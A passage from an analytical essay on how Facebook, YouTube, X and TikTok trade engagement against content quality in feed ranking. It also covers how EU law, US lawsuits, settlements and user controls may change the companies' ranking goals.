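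Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. He told investors the same month that showing fewer viral videos had already cut viewing by about 50 million hours a day, which works out at roughly two minutes per daily user. In internal memos and training videos, staff gave a second motive, that the company feared users might eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives.

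In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly rose. Facebook had given up some time spent in exchange for a kind of engagement it cared about more.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many of them from readers attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. A former Facebook employee recalls on the blog of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, that the experiments that most increased meaningful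 social interactions (MSI) also boosted low-quality posts the most.

Some of these witnesses had a commercial interest. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, where Hagey and Horwitz published their report, had a commercial agreement with Facebook. But outside evidence is consistent with their accounts. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on divisive topics did better after the change. Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* uses a 2018 Facebook update to estimate the effect of surrounding people with others like themselves, and finds that it increases misinformation and polarisation in the news they consume.

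### The fix Zuckerberg wouldn't extend

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later traced part of the problem with these reshares to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along the reshare chain would comment on it or share it. Reducing this term for civic and health posts cut false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

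Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is almost exactly the sceptics' constrained optimisation problem, with the limit given as "material" instead of a number. The source is good, but it is Stepanov's summary of a meeting, and Zuckerberg's own wording may have been milder.

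Facebook did weaken reshares in another way that year. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes how the company cut the weight on a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. The two posts from the earlier example show why this might not help. If comments stayed at 30, the scores would be:

| | Jab | Explainer | Jab's score as a multiple of the explainer's |
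|---|---|---|---|
| Comments 30, reshares 30 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| Comments 30, reshares 1.5 | 1.28 | 0.375 | 3.4 |

Both scores fall, but the jab's relative lead grows because its score depends more on comments. Narayanan suspects the real change backfired in this way. In a passage about Fox News, he quotes a former social media producer who recalled deliberately posting divisive items because they drew comments.

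### "Bad for the world"

The best-documented case is from November 2020, when Facebook staff posted the results of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)" on the internal network. The team had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and used it to demote posts that users would probably call bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reviewed a summary of the results for *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

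The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. It then tried a second version, which demoted more posts but demoted each one less strongly. Sessions and time spent did not change, but more objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than under the first version. The company approved the second version.

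One possible reason the gentler version lost fewer sessions is that losses grow with the square of how far each post is demoted, as assumed earlier. Suppose demoting 1% of posts by a full step reduces sessions by one unit. Demoting 4% of posts by a quarter of a step is the same total demotion but reduces sessions by only 4 × (1/4)², or a quarter of a unit. However, the worst posts then fall only a quarter as far.

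In the summary, the team doesn't mention an executive rejecting the first version. The team changed course after it saw sessions fall, knowing that executives watched that number closely. If teams often do this, counting the proposals that executives rejected will understate how much the concern for engagement limits quality changes, because the proposals that would reduce engagement most never reach executives.

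The same month, as false claims about the presidential election went viral, Zuckerberg agreed to a much stronger intervention for a short time. Facebook gives news publishers a secret score for the quality of their journalism, which normally plays a minor role in ranking, and he let the company increase its weight. CNN, *The New York Times* and NPR became more visible, while highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the company had never planned to make it permanent. Nobody has shown that Facebook ended the change because of lost engagement, since even the staff who wanted to keep it didn't know how it would affect time spent on the platform.

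Staff described political obstacles as well as engagement. One proposed tool would have told people that they had interacted with false news, and another would have demoted posts that provoke many hateful comments. According to anonymous sources, policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second because the tools would mostly affect the right. Rosen disputed this, saying the first tool hadn't worked well enough and the second could punish publishers for their followers' comments. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, added that Facebook never changed the feed "solely" because of time spent, and that the people talking to the reporters had no power to make decisions. That is a fair objection to the anonymous accounts, but it doesn't affect the team's written summary of its own experiment.

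### Politics without comments or shares

In 2021, Facebook did much of what Zuckerberg had been unwilling to do the year before. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced tests of showing people less politics. Stepanov was the manager who had briefed Zuckerberg. On 31 August, the company said it would put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and more on predicted negative feedback. The actual change went further than the company had said, because staff wrote in a later internal document that "we take away all weight by which we uprank a post" for predicted comments or shares. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes this line from *The Wall Street Journal* and reports that people used Facebook less as a result. The company decided that the change was worth the drop in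 use.

Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. It is the clearest case of a company accepting less engagement in the hope of better discussion, though Techdirt gives no figure for the loss. The loss may well have been small, since Facebook said political content made up only about 3% of what Americans saw.

The timing fits the sceptics' view that platform owners give quality more weight when the pressure on them changes. Between the refusal and the launch, rioters stormed the US Capitol and critics blamed Facebook for helping them organise. Users were also telling the company in surveys that they were tired of strife. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. Staff called the approach "defensible" because it didn't suppress particular opinions or depend on an unreliable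 classifier.

In the earlier example, the change puts the explainer ahead of the jab, 0.06 to 0.05. But a holiday photo with the same predicted engagement as the explainer would keep its points for comments and shares and score about 0.38 under the 2020 weights. Unless Facebook rescaled the scores of political posts, the change demoted political posts in general, including good ones.

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further. Tired of accusations of bias and censorship, they chose the most drastic option they considered, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to the same *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted by Election Law Blog. Zuckerberg also hoped to get usage growing again, according to Social Media Today.

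After Facebook muted political content, engagement with traditional news outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, while less trustworthy outlets gained, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. Users complained more about misinformation and gave less through Facebook's fundraising tool. Engagement on Facebook didn't rise, and the share of American users who thought it was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. Staff warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and were bothered instead by the divisiveness and misinformation in it.

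Zuckerberg ended the plan by the end of June 2022. According to The Washington Times (2023), Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company had tested various approaches and settled on ones that reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want". Neither side of the dispute would have predicted this episode very well. Zuckerberg made the news in people's feeds worse without gaining engagement, apparently because he mainly wanted a less controversial reputation.

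*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) follows 40 American news outlets on Facebook from 2016 to February 2025. After accounting for changes in how much the outlets posted and how users engaged with other content, it attributes the decline in news visibility to Facebook's ranking.

### The reversal of January 2025

Meta changed direction again on 7 January 2025, when it said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes instead, on the model of X's Community Notes. It also began to treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, ranking them by signals such as likes and views. In April 2023, Stepanov and Gupta had reported that Facebook was moving away from ranking political posts by engagement and towards using surveys about what people found informative or worth their time.

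The end of fact-checking affected ranking directly. Facebook often reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had marked false, but it does not do this to posts that receive notes.

Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes Meta's explanation that it had built complex systems partly in response to "societal and political pressure", that this approach had "gone too far", and that it was making too many mistakes. Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would now "catch less bad stuff" in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. The company published no test weighing the quality of discussion against engagement. The announcement came 13 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Zuckerberg cited the recent elections. As in 2021, the political climate explains the timing better than any advance in modelling.

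### YouTube gives up clicks

YouTube's choices reflect better on the company, partly because YouTube is the main source of information about them. When it ranked videos by clicks, misleading and often sexualised thumbnails spread. In 2012 it began to use watch time in its ranking. YouTube says views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change.

Watch time then had its own side effects. *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values* gives a former employee's recollection of padded videos and thumbnails that were still racy. YouTube began using survey answers in 2017 to catch such problems. It has described the surveys in some detail, but has not said how much watch time, if any, it gave up by acting on them.

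YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, is stronger evidence. Managers kept the demotion even though watch time fell at first and the company was then trying to reach a billion hours of viewing a day.

### X and its owner

X is a simpler case, because its owner makes the decisions himself and often announces them. Soon after buying the company, Elon Musk described his policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach", meaning that hateful posts could stay up but X would show them to fewer people. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's own posts by 1,000, after one of his tweets about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than President Biden's. The reported change served Musk's own wishes, with no obvious benefit to revenue or discussion quality.

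In October 2023, Musk wrote that posts with links did poorly because X's algorithm was meant to maximise time spent on X, and people who click a link leave. But readers who want to check a claim against the original article have to leave X to do so. The policy may help explain why Gauthier and colleagues found so little news in X's ranked feed that summer.

In January 2025, Musk said the opposite of what this policy implies when he promised to promote more informative and entertaining posts. He said too much negativity was raising the time people spent on X without raising "unregretted user time". His distinction is close to the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model between the wanted and unwanted parts of a session. But none of the weights Foreground Digital lists from X's code applies to regret.

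### Decisions with a price in money

Most of these trade-offs were measured in sessions or minutes, so it is hard to say how much money a company turned down. One Facebook experiment gives more direct evidence about revenue. A researcher switched off the ranking for some users, who scrolled further to find anything interesting, saw more advertisements and brought in more revenue. They also hid 50% more posts, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Facebook kept the ranking despite the short-term revenue gain from switching it off, which fits the view that leaders look further ahead.

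Meta limited how much revenue it would give up to act against suspicious advertisers. Reuters reported in November 2025, from internal documents, that Meta had estimated it would earn about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. If such advertisements earned money at the rate estimated for 2024, the team could have removed less than 2% of that income before reaching the limit.

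Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which were meant to discourage them but also brought in money from those who kept advertising. People who clicked on one scam advertisement were likely to see more, because the system chose advertisements by predicted interest.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, and said the 0.15% figure came from a document projecting revenue and was not a hard limit. But a manager had written about revenue "guardrails", which suggests staff treated the figure as more than a forecast. Meta's limit on demoting bad posts could be looser, because it earns money directly from scam advertisements but only indirectly, through attention, from hostile posts. However, the case for removing scams was unusually strong, since few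 people would defend them as free expression or as something users want.

### Counting the cases

Seven of these decisions involved a known or expected loss.

| Decision | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube counts watch time as well as clicks, 2012 | 20% fewer views at first | Kept |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | 0.5% of watch time after three weeks | Kept |
| Facebook favours interactions over passive viewing, 2018 | Less time spent | Kept |
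| Facebook considers extending its reshare fix, 2020 | Possible loss of interactions | Refused if the loss was "material" |
| Facebook strongly demotes posts that are "bad for the world", 2020 | Fewer sessions | Replaced by a weaker version |
| Facebook ignores predicted comments and shares on political posts, 2021 | Less use of Facebook | Kept, then Meta changed course in 2025 |
| Meta acts against scam advertisers, 2025 | Revenue | Limited to 0.15%, though Meta disputes that this was firm |

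Companies do sometimes give up engagement. They accepted the loss in four cases and avoided or limited it in three. But in the first three cases, the company gained on a measure closer to its long-run interest. Retention rose after YouTube's first change, watch time recovered after its second, and Facebook's daily users mostly increased in 2018. An owner who cared only about growth would have wanted all three changes, and the 2018 change probably made discussion worse.

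That leaves the 2021 change to political posts as the only case in which a company knowingly accepted a loss with no reported recovery. The change affected a small part of the feed and came during intense public pressure, and Meta reversed it within four years. Seven cases from two companies are too few for a precise estimate, and leaks may overstate how often leaders refused such changes. Still, the owner's goal seems to have limited the losses a company would accept for better quality, and that limit seems to have changed with the politics around the company.

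### What the companies say they optimise

Companies describe their goals differently to different audiences. Meta (2021) answered questions from Senator Chris Coons, who cited testimony that the company no longer judged its teams by time spent but still relied on sessions and weekly active users. Reuters reported that jurors in a 2026 Los Angeles trial saw emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg set goals of raising time spent by more than 10%. He testified that Meta had since changed its approach.

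Meta's policy staff now say that Instagram aims for "user value", and its engineers describe survey models that predict what people find interesting. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had improved quality so much that time spent rose by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in one quarter. He was using time spent as proof of quality, and the company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model goes wrong by making the same inference.

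YouTube says it aims for viewers' long-term satisfaction, which it judges from surveys, likes, dislikes and viewing. TikTok says it recommends videos by how likely a user is to be interested in them, and that it treats watching a video to the end as a strong sign of interest. Musk says he wants X to maximise "unregretted user-seconds", but he hasn't explained how the company would measure regret.

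## Whether law and the courts can change the goal

Meta reversed its 2021 change to political posts after the political mood shifted, but a law could keep up the pressure for longer. The European Union already has a law that covers ranking directly, and in 2026 American juries and state governments made companies pay for how they design their apps.

### A ban, a duty or a price

The law can influence a company's decisions by banning a feature, requiring the company to assess and reduce risks, or making it pay for harm. The earlier example of the hostile jab and the explainer shows how differently these measures work.

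If a regulator bans autoplay, the company loses the viewing time that autoplay added. But it still ranks posts the same way, so posts that take a jab at someone stay at the top.

Under a duty to keep some harm below a limit, the company still maximises engagement, but only among the feeds that meet the limit. If it could comply only by ranking the explainer first, it would raise the weight on quality just enough to do so, which would cost a company of Meta's size about $101 million a quarter.

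A fine works if it falls as the feed improves, because the company then keeps raising the weight as long as each increase saves more in fines than it loses in revenue from sessions. In the example, for the explainer to rank first, the fine would have to fall by about $36 million a quarter for every 0.1 added to the weight. A fixed fine of any size would leave the weight at zero, because the company would owe the same amount whichever post it ranked first.

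None of these changes what the owner wants, but the second and third can change which posts are most profitable to rank first. A measure that does this affects the ranking objective, unlike one that changes only how the app presents posts.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), now fully in force, is the EU's main law on online platforms. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes its Article 27 as a transparency rule for recommender systems. Platforms must set out in their terms the main criteria that decide what people see, and why some count for more than others. X has gone well beyond this by publishing its ranking weights. A company can rank entirely by predicted engagement and still comply with Article 27, as long as it discloses this in its terms.

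Under Article 38, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This option does nothing for people who never switch to it. It also restricts the data a ranking uses, not its goal, so a feed without profiling could still put the most-liked posts first. Judging by Germano and colleagues' model, removing personalisation would probably reduce polarisation but not misinformation.

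Under Articles 34 and 35, the same large platforms must assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their services create. These include risks to minors, public health, mental well-being, elections and "civic discourse", so the law does extend to the quality of discussion. The legal researcher Cecilia Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the assessment must cover how the design of a recommender system affects these risks. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the ranking.

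In principle, these two articles cover the ranking objective, because the European Commission, which enforces them against the largest platforms, can insist on a constraint that changes the order of the feed. But the company writes the first assessment and proposes its own safeguards, and the Commission has to show that they fall short, often using data the company holds.

### The Commission's findings of 2026

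In 2026, the Commission made three preliminary findings about compulsive use. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation. The company can reply and offer changes before the Commission decides, and can challenge the decision in court.

The first came on 6 February, when the Commission found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It also objected to autoplay and the highly personalised feed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the investigators used TikTok's risk reports and internal data as well as outside research. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to fight them by every available means. Isola told Stokel-Walker that TikTok's existing screen-time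 limits were evidently not enough for the Commission, and that earlier cases had taken a year or more to resolve.

On 10 July the Commission found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks that infinite scroll and autoplay on its apps pose to users' mental health, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). If Meta removed only these two features, people would probably scroll less, but the value function would still rank the same post first.

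The 6 November finding concerns the ranking itself. The more someone watches a certain kind of video, the more of it TikTok shows them, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this "rabbit hole" effect can damage mental health, and faults both TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures against it.

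TikTok's 2025 risk report shows how much latitude a company has when it assesses its own risks. Isola finds that TikTok rated a whole category of "online engagement risks" as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, without rating the recommender's part separately. Its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on themes that are allowed but could do harm if repeated. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows. As evidence that the risk had fallen, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, so, as Isola points out, the removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

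A regulator could check that directly by measuring the share of sessions in which a vulnerable user sees five such videos in a row, and could set a limit. Limiting repetition is a common technique. X already lowers the scores of an author's later posts in a batch, and TikTok could do the same to videos that repeat a theme. TikTok would still be maximising engagement within the limit, so it would fill the gap with the next most compelling video. The limit would help someone caught in a run of videos about despair, but it would do much less about a feed that alternates between insults to politicians and celebrity gossip.

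### An off switch for addictive features

In May 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said the risks to children were "the result of business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity" (Euronews, *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm*, 2026). Albert, Sax and Helberger's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) likewise traces addictive design to the incentives of companies that depend on engagement.

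On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. The proposed remedy is milder than the diagnosis, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent companion proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

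Article 17 of the proposal covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who answered its consultation and wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured letting consumers opt in. People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

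Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tedious that people came to resent the law. The proposal would guard against this by banning manipulative interfaces outright. It would also ban designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

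A less conspicuous clause could matter more for ranking. Sibony and colleagues note that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law forbids practices that unfairly distort such decisions, most obviously purchases. Under the new wording, a company that misled people into scrolling for another half hour could break the law even if nobody bought anything. It could be argued that this covers a feed full of misleading headlines, but a court or regulator would have to accept that argument. The specific duties in Article 17 don't depend on it.

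Breaking the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force. The Commission wants an off switch of this kind, but no company yet has to provide one under this proposal.

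### The Los Angeles verdict

American pressure on platforms has come mainly through the courts, in the form of damages. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman by designing addictive services, and awarded $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the verdict came a day after another in New Mexico.

The jurors had seen the emails in which Mark Zuckerberg set targets for time spent, so Meta's goal was part of the evidence against it. But the jury could only award damages and couldn't tell Meta what to rank by.

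On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No appeals court appears to have ruled by early December, so a higher court could still throw out the verdict.

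The Los Angeles cases are bellwethers, or test cases that help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. Since the first verdict, the companies have avoided another from the same group:

- In July, a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, reports this).
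- On 28 October, jury selection began in a case brought by two plaintiffs against Meta and Snap. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* lists endless scrolling among the features they blamed.
- Two days later Meta settled, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports. Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the trial before it had properly started (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

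Settlements pay plaintiffs quickly, but they leave the law unclear. No appeals court has yet said which designs a company must avoid, so engineers can't easily build the legal requirements into a ranking system.

### What Meta agreed with the states

The largest case didn't reach a verdict either. A coalition of states sued Meta in 2023 over features they said drove compulsive use by children. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, all except Florida, New Mexico and Texas. The company still faces suits from individuals and school districts, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states in the case before her. Massachusetts, which had sued in its own courts, said it would seek approval separately.

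Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). It must also limit users under 18 to a total of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, block both apps for them from midnight to 6 a.m., and impose pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes in a day. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that only a parent can lift the daily limit and the night block, that Meta must stop showing like counts to under-18s, and that an independent auditor will check compliance.

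Most of these measures regulate the interface. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, such rules can help users substantially even if the company's goal stays the same. In the feed with a moreishness of 0.8, the user saw six posts a session, four of them unwanted, and got no net benefit. If a pause always freed the user after at most two unwanted posts, the average number of unwanted posts would fall from 4 to 1.44, and the user's welfare would rise from zero to 2.56. If the company responded by making every post irresistible, the user would see exactly two unwanted posts a session and have a welfare of 2, which is still better than before. Real pauses will work less well, since a teenager can tap through them.

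The daily limit also removes much of Meta's incentive to make the feed more compelling for its heaviest users. If a more compelling feed would raise everyone's use by 10%, Meta would gain six minutes from a teenager who now spends an hour a day on its apps, but no time from one who already reaches the two-hour limit. Meta can still earn more from the heaviest users by showing more advertisements per minute.

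One part of the deal does concern ranking. California's attorney general says under-18s will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, says Meta must prompt them with clear options to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. A prompt is better than a setting buried in a menu, but both features stay on by default.

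The terms also depend on Meta's rivals. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar ones, the limit drops to one hour on each platform, the night block grows to nine hours and both last ten years. Meta's payment can also rise by as much as $4.9 billion. Meta has a reason to agree to pay more when its rivals face the same rules. A teenager blocked from Instagram at midnight can open TikTok, so Meta loses less if both apps are blocked. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the framework "right away" because teenagers move between dozens of apps, according to MLex (2026). Much the same reasoning applies to hostile posts. People whose feeds researchers had cleaned spent some of the time they saved on other sites, so a company loses less if its rivals must clean their feeds too.

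### What the penalties are worth

The table shows each sum as days of Meta's revenue, based on the about $702 million a day the company took in from July to September 2026.

| | Amount | Meta's revenue for |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, if Meta paid all of it | $6 million | 12 minutes |
| Settlement with the states, minimum | $12.2 billion | 17 days |
| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1 billion | 24 days |
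| Largest possible DSA fine (6% of a year's revenue) | $15.5 billion | 22 days |
| For comparison: 1% more time spent, for a year | $2.5 billion | 3.6 days |

Meta would need to lose about 420 verdicts like the Los Angeles one every year to cancel the gain from a 1% rise in time spent. That is conceivable with so many claims outstanding, which helps explain why the companies keep settling. Four states had sought far more, about $1.4 trillion, a calculation Meta called "unmoored" (Law360's *Meta Pans States' Bid For $1.4T In Social Media Addiction MDL*).

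Spread over ten years, the maximum settlement comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.7% of revenue, which is enough for a company to notice. But Meta owes most of it whether its feeds get better or worse, so the payment punishes past conduct without rewarding a better ranking. The threat of another lawsuit can change the ranking if Meta expects juries to award more when a feed does more harm.

The DSA's penalties could outweigh the gains from ignoring it, at least on paper. Suppose Europe supplies a quarter of a company's revenue and a redesign would cut that by 10%. The company would lose 2.5% of its worldwide revenue every year. A fine of 6% of annual worldwide revenue equals about 2.4 years of that loss, so a company that expected proceedings to last longer might prefer to pay the fine. But the DSA also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover against a company that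 defies a final decision. At the maximum rate, refusing would cost the company twice as much as the redesign.

The Commission might not go that far. For TikTok, 6% of the $186 billion in revenue that its parent company ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025 would be about $11 billion. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law* says the first fine under the DSA went to X in December 2025. That fine was €120 million and concerned matters such as X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements, not the way it ranks posts.

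### Speech and liability

One of American companies' two main defences is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the app's design, not any post. In April 2026 the highest court of Massachusetts accepted a version of this argument, ruling that Section 230 doesn't automatically protect a company from claims about how it designs its own product.

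Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as product defects and so gutted Section 230 without repealing it. The objection is strongest against claims about ranking. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video contains, but a claim that a feed showed someone too many sad videos is hard to separate from a complaint about the videos' content.

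The other defence is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in its feeds, made under its own content standards, as protected expression. It did not decide whether algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. If lower courts decide they aren't, a company that ranks purely by predicted engagement would have a weaker defence than one that also scores posts for quality. This could give companies a legal reason to add a quality score, though perhaps only a token one.

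New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Senate Bill 976, both passed in 2024, bar platforms from using minors' personal data to rank their feeds unless a parent agrees. These laws address ranking more directly than most of the settlement does, but like Article 38, they restrict the data used for ranking without changing its goal. A platform could still show every child the most popular posts. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts from minors. Meta has now agreed to hide them anyway, so a settlement can contain terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

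### Accuracy and civility

Almost all of these measures target compulsive use, harm to minors or both. They suit the harm people do to themselves by scrolling for too long, but do little for third parties, such as the subject of a rumour or people who have to live with nastier politics. A two-hour limit, for example, doesn't stop a teenager from spending the whole time on hostile posts.

Discussion quality is hard to regulate partly because it has no agreed measure, whereas a regulator can count hours, notifications and night-time visits. In the United States, the First Amendment is another obstacle because an order to rank accurate or civil posts higher would regulate the content of speech, and courts rarely allow that. Most people, including many who dislike how companies rank posts, would not want a government to control ranking anyway.

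European law gives regulators more scope to act because it requires platforms to assess risks to "civic discourse". The Commission used this part of the law in December 2024, when it opened a case into whether TikTok had done enough about the risk of people manipulating its recommender system during Romania's presidential election. Election interference is a narrower problem than bad discussion, though, and its culprits are easier to identify. A duty to assess the effect of a weight on replies, and to publish the result of the launch test, would address the choices that affect everyday arguments much more directly. Articles 34 and 35 could probably support such a duty.

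American law has so far addressed hate speech and misinformation mainly by holding companies to what they say about them. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 a jury found Meta had lied 26 times, on subjects including hate speech, misinformation and data privacy. A case like this makes it riskier for a company to break a public promise about ranking, which could make Meta's claim that it aims for "user value", or Musk's that he wants "unregretted user-seconds", somewhat more credible. But it doesn't require a company to improve its ranking, and the easiest way to comply is, unfortunately, to promise less.

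## Whether user choice, subscriptions or new owners can change the goal

The laws and settlements so far limit what the company may do with the feed but leave it in charge. Other proposals would let users adjust the ranking themselves or get it from a third party, replace advertisers with subscribers, or have someone with different aims buy the platform. Any of these can improve discussion only if control of the feed passes to someone who wants something other than engagement.

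### Settings that few people change

The simplest way to give users control over their feed is a setting, such as "see less like this" or a switch to a chronological feed, but few people use one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where most of the platforms said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users actively use such controls. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Europe's rule that large platforms must offer a feed without profiling faces the same difficulty, since users have to choose that feed.

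A Meta test of hiding like counts shows how much depends on the default setting. According to an internal document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they were visible by default, while 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 65% of people cared enough to bring the counts back, fewer than 1% cared enough to hide them, and the remaining 34% or so accepted whatever Meta had chosen. So people who dislike the default can change it, but Meta's choice of default decides whether about a third of users see the counts. The document became public through a lawsuit in which the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) accuses Meta of vetoing Project Daisy, the plan to hide like counts. The state says Meta was worried about revenue.

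*Beyond Engagement* (Stray, 2021) reports that only 1 or 2% of users adjusted a control on the platforms represented at an earlier workshop. Better design can help, and one platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold, partly by making them easier to find. But Stray points out that a tenfold increase would still leave most people on the default.

Some controls may also do very little. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports complaints from TikTok users that pressing "Not Interested" doesn't stop similar videos from appearing. Stray lists a 2018 study that found people appreciate even controls that have no effect, so users' approval doesn't prove that a control works.

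### What people choose when someone asks

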